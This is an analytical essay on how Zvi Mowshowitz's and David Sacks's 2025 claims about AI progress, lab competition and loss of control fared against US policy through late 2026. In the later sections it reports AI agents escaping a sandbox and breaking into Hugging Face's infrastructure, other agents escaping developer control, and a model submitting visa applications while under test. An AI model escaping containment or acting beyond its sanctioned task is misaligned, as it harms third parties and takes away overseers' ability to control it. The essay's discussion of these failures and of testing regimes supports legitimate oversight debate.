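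He also denied that GPT-5 explained the government's policy. The Financial Times had cited analysts who said that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had therefore turned to making American chips and models dominant. "Causation doesn't run backwards in time," Mowshowitz answered. The administration had already made a deal to supply AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, and Sacks had for months been describing the AI race as a contest for market share. The order of events shows that GPT-5 didn't cause the policy, but not that the policy was wrong, since later evidence can support a decision made for other reasons.

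Mowshowitz worried more about people who hadn't yet made up their minds. He quoted Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, as saying that "tons of people who barely use AI" in Washington were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed.

The podcast hosts had conceded more than their attacks suggested. In his reply to the May episode, Mowshowitz noted that they agreed several times that AI poses an existential risk, and he offered to talk with them in public or in private. He also recalled that Sacks had written in 2024 that AGI is "a potential successor species". Mowshowitz suspected that the hosts sometimes used "existential risk" to mean the effect on jobs, so they may have conceded less than it seems. But Sacks, at least, distinguished the two early in the episode, when he named a superintelligence that "grows beyond our control" and widespread job loss as separate worries and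 called both legitimate.

### What level competition does and doesn't rule out

Mowshowitz answered Sacks's August post directly, but only in passing. In *AI #129* (2025), his newsletter for the following week, he wrote that Sacks kept declaring the doomers wrong "because the predicted consequences of things that haven't happened yet, haven't happened yet". Elsewhere in the issue he said that people were quick to assume a plateau because it would be so convenient, since nobody would have to face risks or make hard choices.

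That answer works better against Krishnan than against Sacks, who had said not only that no catastrophe had occurred but also that companies were overtaking one another. If one lab were going to pull far ahead, its lead should start to grow before it has a superintelligence, and in August 2025 no lab's lead was growing. A few weeks later Mowshowitz disputed the related claim that all the labs' models were about the same. He said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had distinct strengths, and that he had changed his main model several times that year. But this is close to what Sacks meant by companies overtaking one another, and Mowshowitz admitted that the competition was "closer than one would have expected".

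Still, it isn't clear how much we can infer about the future from the close race. The runaway lead depends on AI that can do much of an AI researcher's job. If no model could do that yet, the labs would have looked just as close whether or not a take-off lay ahead. At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that the company's training methods foreshadowed "a recursive self-improvement loop", the process Sacks thought had failed to appear. Mowshowitz suspected that Bubeck meant something much weaker. Sacks's evidence makes it less likely that one company will start such a process far ahead of the others, but it gives little indication of how fast AI would advance afterward.

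News reports interpreted Sacks' post differently. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reported his main point as the fading of fears that a single model would dominate all others, which is what his evidence supports. Fortune (2025) reported a broader message, that fears of AI's malevolence were misguided and humanity remained firmly in charge.

The broader message doesn't follow, because people can lose control of AI without any one lab being ahead. This would happen if someone built a system much more capable than people before anyone knew how to control it. It can happen as easily with five closely matched labs as with one leader, and a lab with four rivals close behind has less time for testing. Tim Blais doesn't mention a leading lab in his argument about the danger of creatures smarter than people.

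Sacks's answer was a balance of power, an idea he took from the investor Balaji Srinivasan. Many groups of people, each working with its own AI, would keep one another in check. This would help against a company or government trying to use AI to dominate everyone else. It might also help if one lab's system went wrong, since the others could respond. But it assumes that each group controls its own AI, which is the point in dispute. If the labs train their models in similar ways, the models may also share flaws.

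Sacks's remark that models don't set their own goals, and need constant prompting and checking, is more directly relevant to control. But he was describing the models of August 2025, and the labs were already trying to build agents that need less supervision.

### The record since August 2025

GPT-5 was contributing to scientific research within three months of its launch, which some had taken as a sign that AI was stalling. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collected short case studies in which the model produced new steps in ongoing work. Half of the fourteen authors worked at OpenAI, and a collection of successes can't show how often the model failed. But the other authors included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and researchers at several universities and a national laboratory.

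Programming changed even more visibly. In January 2026 Willison wrote that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had marked an inflection point in November 2025. Each was somewhat better than the model before it, but the small gains had crossed "an invisible capability line", and the models could suddenly solve many much harder coding problems. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6, and in November 2026 Willison published an article titled "Three LLM inflection points in twelve months". Progress did not stall after GPT-5, and those who made policy on the assumption that it had were wrong. Marcus's narrower claim is harder to judge, because new releases don't show how much of the improvement came from larger models and how much from better training.

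Some forecasts from the other side fared badly too. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and almost all of it within a year. Mowshowitz said at the time that he would bet against this. About six months later he estimated the real figure at around 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that companies put into use. He thought Amodei had misjudged the speed of adoption more than the tools' capabilities, and advised readers to trust Anthropic's projections less. He also found Amodei's warnings about white-collar jobs sincere but too aggressive, a view close to Sacks's.

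Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the end of August 2025 that the company still expected "powerful AI" to be buildable by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027. Mowshowitz said he would be very surprised if that happened, but that nobody could rule it out. By then he had pushed back his own timeline, as reflected in the title of The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* (2025). The speed of progress in 2026 makes Clark's date look less far-fetched now, but outsiders will have trouble checking it, because a company might be able to build such a system without releasing one.

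Sacks's observation about the competition has held up better than Krishnan's claim about AGI. In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have models of similar strength, so anyone who was confident that one lab would have pulled away by now was wrong. Neither the close competition nor the rapid progress settles whether a system far more capable than people would be safe, though the progress brings such a system closer.

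The most direct evidence on control comes from the summer of 2026, when, according to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks of each other. In July OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems, and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Competition among several labs did not prevent these failures. People noticed the failures and could announce them, which is a long way from humanity permanently losing control. But they give the worry about control more support than it had when Sacks called it legitimate but hyped beyond the evidence.

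## How long the shift lasted

In February 2025 Mowshowitz expected the new mood to do great damage but thought it might not last. In his post on the Paris summit, he wrote that hopes for international coordination were collapsing and that the chance for federal regulation might already have passed. He added that governments could still change course "in quite a hurry", because AI would keep improving and would probably cause crises that nobody could ignore. About a week later he counted at least five abrupt changes of mood about AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and said another within two months would not surprise him.

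A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where Mowshowitz also posts, disagreed, expecting no such change for four years because politicians and the news would concentrate on the least relevant topics until it was too late for a new mood to matter. A reader of the Paris post thought job losses would bring the change, because angry constituents push politicians to act.

Mowshowitz was gloomier about what a change would bring, since he expected any federal action to be a rushed response to a crisis. The administration also seemed about to lose the staff it would need, because it was preparing to fire every "probationary" employee, meaning anyone recently hired or promoted, at the agency that housed the AI Safety Institute. Most government AI specialists were recent hires, so he warned that the firings would gut the institute and leave the government unable to test models on classified matters.

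Mowshowitz thought the officials who planned the cuts wanted fewer government employees of every kind and weren't hostile to AI safety in particular. But he called preserving the institute, even under different leadership, his "red line", because its work also helped companies and agencies that wanted to adopt AI faster. He asked readers to publicize the threat. Some commenters worried that attention from safety advocates would only make the institute a target.

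### The moratorium

Congress gave the first sign of a change less than five months after Paris. House Republicans had added a moratorium to Trump's budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In *AI #123*, Mowshowitz wrote that it had come "dangerously close to passing" before Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, backed out of a compromise she had negotiated.

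The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, and it isn't evidence that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. Mowshowitz agreed with the analyst Daniel Eth that there had been a preference cascade, in which people join a side once they see that it is winning. After a majority had turned against the moratorium, Republican leaders tried to make the vote unanimous, which hid how divided the party was.

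Supporters of the moratorium often cited a count of more than 1,000 state AI bills. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found that roughly 40 percent of them weren't really about AI, and that about 90 percent of the rest imposed no specific requirements on developers. He estimated that at most 40 proposed bills a year mattered for frontier development. About four in five state bills never become law, which leaves perhaps eight laws a year. Mowshowitz thought the figure of 1,000 meant little, but he granted that eight laws could add up and that even one could matter a great deal.

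The fight also exposed a split among Trump's supporters. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, described a "Tech Right" that wants innovation and a "Populist Right" that distrusts it. He had testified at a House hearing on using AI to make government more efficient, where a few Republicans warned that AI threatened humanity and that companies were trying to replace God. Thierer saw this as panic, but Mowshowitz thought the lawmakers were "simply right about this", because nobody knows how to keep control of machines more capable than people.

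Mowshowitz thought populists were better at finding problems than at solving them, and that their solutions tended to be destructive or vindictive. He expected them to write the rules without the tech right if it kept attacking every proposal.

The administration kept trying to get rid of state AI rules. Trump later ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws for a Justice Department task force, and to make each state's broadband funding depend on the AI laws it had passed. By April 2026 officials had missed deadlines for this work, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

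### The AI Action Plan

In February Mowshowitz had written that the administration intended to hasten "our collective annihilation". When the White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, he titled his review *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. He had feared the plan would do harm, and instead found proposals that he had wanted for years or hadn't dared to expect:

- research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on controlling AI systems, and on making them robust against attack
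- better methods for evaluating models
- tests of frontier models for national security risks, led by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the Commerce Department had renamed the AI Safety Institute in June
- stricter enforcement of chip export controls, including ways to check where chips are
- screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a biological weapon
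- preparation for serious AI incidents

The plan told agencies to buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias", and Mowshowitz worried that officials could use this to impose a bias of their own. An accompanying order reassured him somewhat because it covered only federal purchases and let companies comply largely by disclosing how they had instructed their models. The plan also proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, and he feared officials would count any rule as burdensome.

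He found many of the good proposals too weak. He asked two questions about the tests for national security risks that the plan did not address: how officials would make sure they saw a model before its release, and what they would do if they found something.

He liked the rhetoric much less. The plan opens with a race for "global dominance" and never mentions AGI, superintelligence or the loss of human control. Mowshowitz thought its authors, who included Dean Ball, were preparing for AGI as best they could without saying so. In his account, both Anthropic and prominent accelerationists welcomed the plan because people worried about AI looked mainly at the proposed actions, while many of the unworried looked mainly at the tone.

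Critics on LessWrong objected that Mowshowitz had separated the two too quickly. He conceded that he should have stressed how terrible he considered both the rhetoric and the administration's overall policy, and his regret grew when he saw how positive everyone else's reviews were. Another reader told him not to change anything, because plenty of people were already judging Trump's rhetoric but few could judge the details of technology policy.

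The critics had the better argument about the plan's tone, which mattered for predicting what the government would do. The plan consisted of recommendations, and officials who think a danger is imaginary are unlikely to spend much money or political effort on it. But this doesn't undermine his praise for the proposals themselves, and the one on testing frontier models matched what the White House wanted a year later.

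### The return of testing in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Even David Sacks, who opposed most AI regulation, later called it a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". Anthropic gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, and the government vetoed some of Anthropic's attempts to add more organizations.

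By early May the White House was negotiating with the leading labs. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described this as a turnaround after the administration spent its first year dismantling Biden's safety policy. It also reported that the companies were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures. CAISI reached testing agreements with developers that month as well.

Trump planned to sign an executive order in May but canceled the event because he worried that the order would obstruct innovation. According to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, anonymous White House sources told Politico that officials had split into three camps. Sacks wanted to favor innovation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons. Chief of Staff Susie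 Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look.

Wiles and Bessent largely got their way on 2 June, when Trump signed a revised order. It required agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities within 60 days and use it to decide which models the policy covered. Companies could then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, compared with 90 days in the canceled draft. The order also set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

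Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) noted that Politico had called the shorter period a victory for the industry. Ball called the order a mistake and a fairly major win for the administration's safety contingent. Politico was comparing the order with the 90-day draft, and Ball with the weaker order he had expected after Trump's remarks. Ball objected most to the secrecy. Few lab employees have security clearances, so researchers might not know whether the order covered the model they were training.

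*Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong post that appears to be by Mowshowitz, calls the policy "de facto mandatory". The order explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement, but the post's author argues that a company dependent on the government's goodwill cannot safely refuse the president. He expected every frontier lab to take part and said a refusal would be a big deal.

He had serious complaints about the order, which seemed to give the central role to the National Security Agency rather than to CAISI, dealt only with hacking, and gave the executive branch great leverage without a law from Congress. But he preferred it to nothing, and thought doing nothing was no longer politically possible. "The Overton Window has shifted," he wrote, referring to the range of policies that people consider acceptable.

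The next step came after several AI agents escaped their developers' control over the summer. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump signed an order on 29 September making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. Separately, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to monitor safety, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results.

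Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord's text, it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. But earlier that day, Trump had promised never to stifle AI's growth. Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), a preference that had changed little since Paris.

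In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications while undergoing tests, and the applications prompted the task force's first "action" (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

On 3 December the task force and the companies set dates for the accord. Semafor's original report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The companies have until 31 December to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a first board review. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI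 labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### How the forecasts held up

Mowshowitz was right that the mood could change, but White House policy turned about 14 months after he wrote, not within the two months he mentioned. He had said only that such a quick change wouldn't surprise him, a claim that is hard to prove wrong. The commenter who expected no change for four years made a bolder forecast and was wrong. The same commenter said any change would come too late to matter, and that is still an open question. The reader who expected job losses to cause the change was wrong about the cause, because a model's skill at hacking led to it first.

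The forecast of a rushed response to a crisis was mostly right. "Crisis" is a loose description of Mythos, which was a frightening new capability rather than a disaster, but the government did improvise. It blocked access to one model before it had a general policy, canceled an order and signed a similar one soon afterward, and kept the criteria secret. International cooperation was also limited. The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything because America was leading.

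Mowshowitz's warning about the firings proved only partly right. The institute survived under the name CAISI, and the government still had specialists who could test models. But the day after Trump signed the June order, Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported that the cuts had "gutted" the security teams the plan needed. The order also relied on other agencies and gave no role to CAISI, the government's main civilian testing body. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why.

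### The accord and his four conditions

In the Paris post, Mowshowitz gave four conditions for relying on voluntary commitments. There must be only a few relevant companies, which others can hold responsible. The companies must be willing to cooperate. Outsiders must be able to see what they are doing. And the government must be able and willing to step in before the situation gets out of control, or if a company breaks its word. He considered all four necessary, and in February 2025 he thought only the requirement for a small number of companies was close to being met.

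The accord covers only the three American labs with a clear lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Center for American Progress also counts Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot as frontier developers, and none of them signed. Their absence matters most for open models from China, which no American auditor can recall.

Companies have become more willing to cooperate, at least on paper. Mark Zuckerberg signed, although Meta was Mowshowitz's main example of an uncooperative company in 2025. But as Rugaber and colleagues noted, the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them, so signing required little of them. A better test will come when an auditor recommends delaying a profitable model. The day before the ceremony, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which suggests that at least one signatory will sometimes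 accept such a delay.

Outsiders still can't see much. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. An honest auditor could help directors catch problems that managers had missed or hidden, but the public announcements don't promise that the government or anyone else outside the company will see the reports. The June order gives officials access to some models, though the process is classified and concerns only hacking. A California law that Newsom signed in September 2025 does more to inform the public, since it requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The administration has been trying to override state laws of this kind.

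The government has shown that it can intervene by limiting access to Mythos and by acting through its task force after the visa incident. But the accord contains no penalty for breaking a promise, and a president who has just promised never to hold the technology back may not want to create one. Timely intervention therefore depends on officials' judgment in the moment, and the accord is not enough to rely on by Mowshowitz's standard. Published audits would fix part of the problem, and a law that let officials delay a release would fix more.

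### Hacking and existential risk

A skeptic can accept this history and still deny that it vindicates Mowshowitz. Officials reacted to a tool that foreign spies and criminals could use against American computers. They could do that without believing that AI might escape human control, let alone kill everyone. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) similarly said in June that AI safety "isn't the centerpiece" of a policy focused on cybersecurity and national security.

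This account correctly describes what officials believed in June, but by autumn it was less complete. The summer's escapes were small failures of control, and so was a model's submission of visa applications during a test. Officials responded to the visa incident even though no foreign enemy was involved. They may still regard such failures as ordinary software faults, and Trump's insistence on the name "super intelligence" doesn't show that he fears the technology.

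In his review of the Action Plan, Mowshowitz praised its security tests despite their narrow motives because "what matters is what we do". A government that can test models for hacking has staff, secure computers and working relationships with the labs that it could use to look for other dangers. But motives also determine what the tests cover. A model could do poorly at hacking and still deceive its developers, and the June order gives officials no reason to look for deception. The government's review also takes place before a company shares a model with outsiders, but by then the lab may have been using the model in its own research for months.
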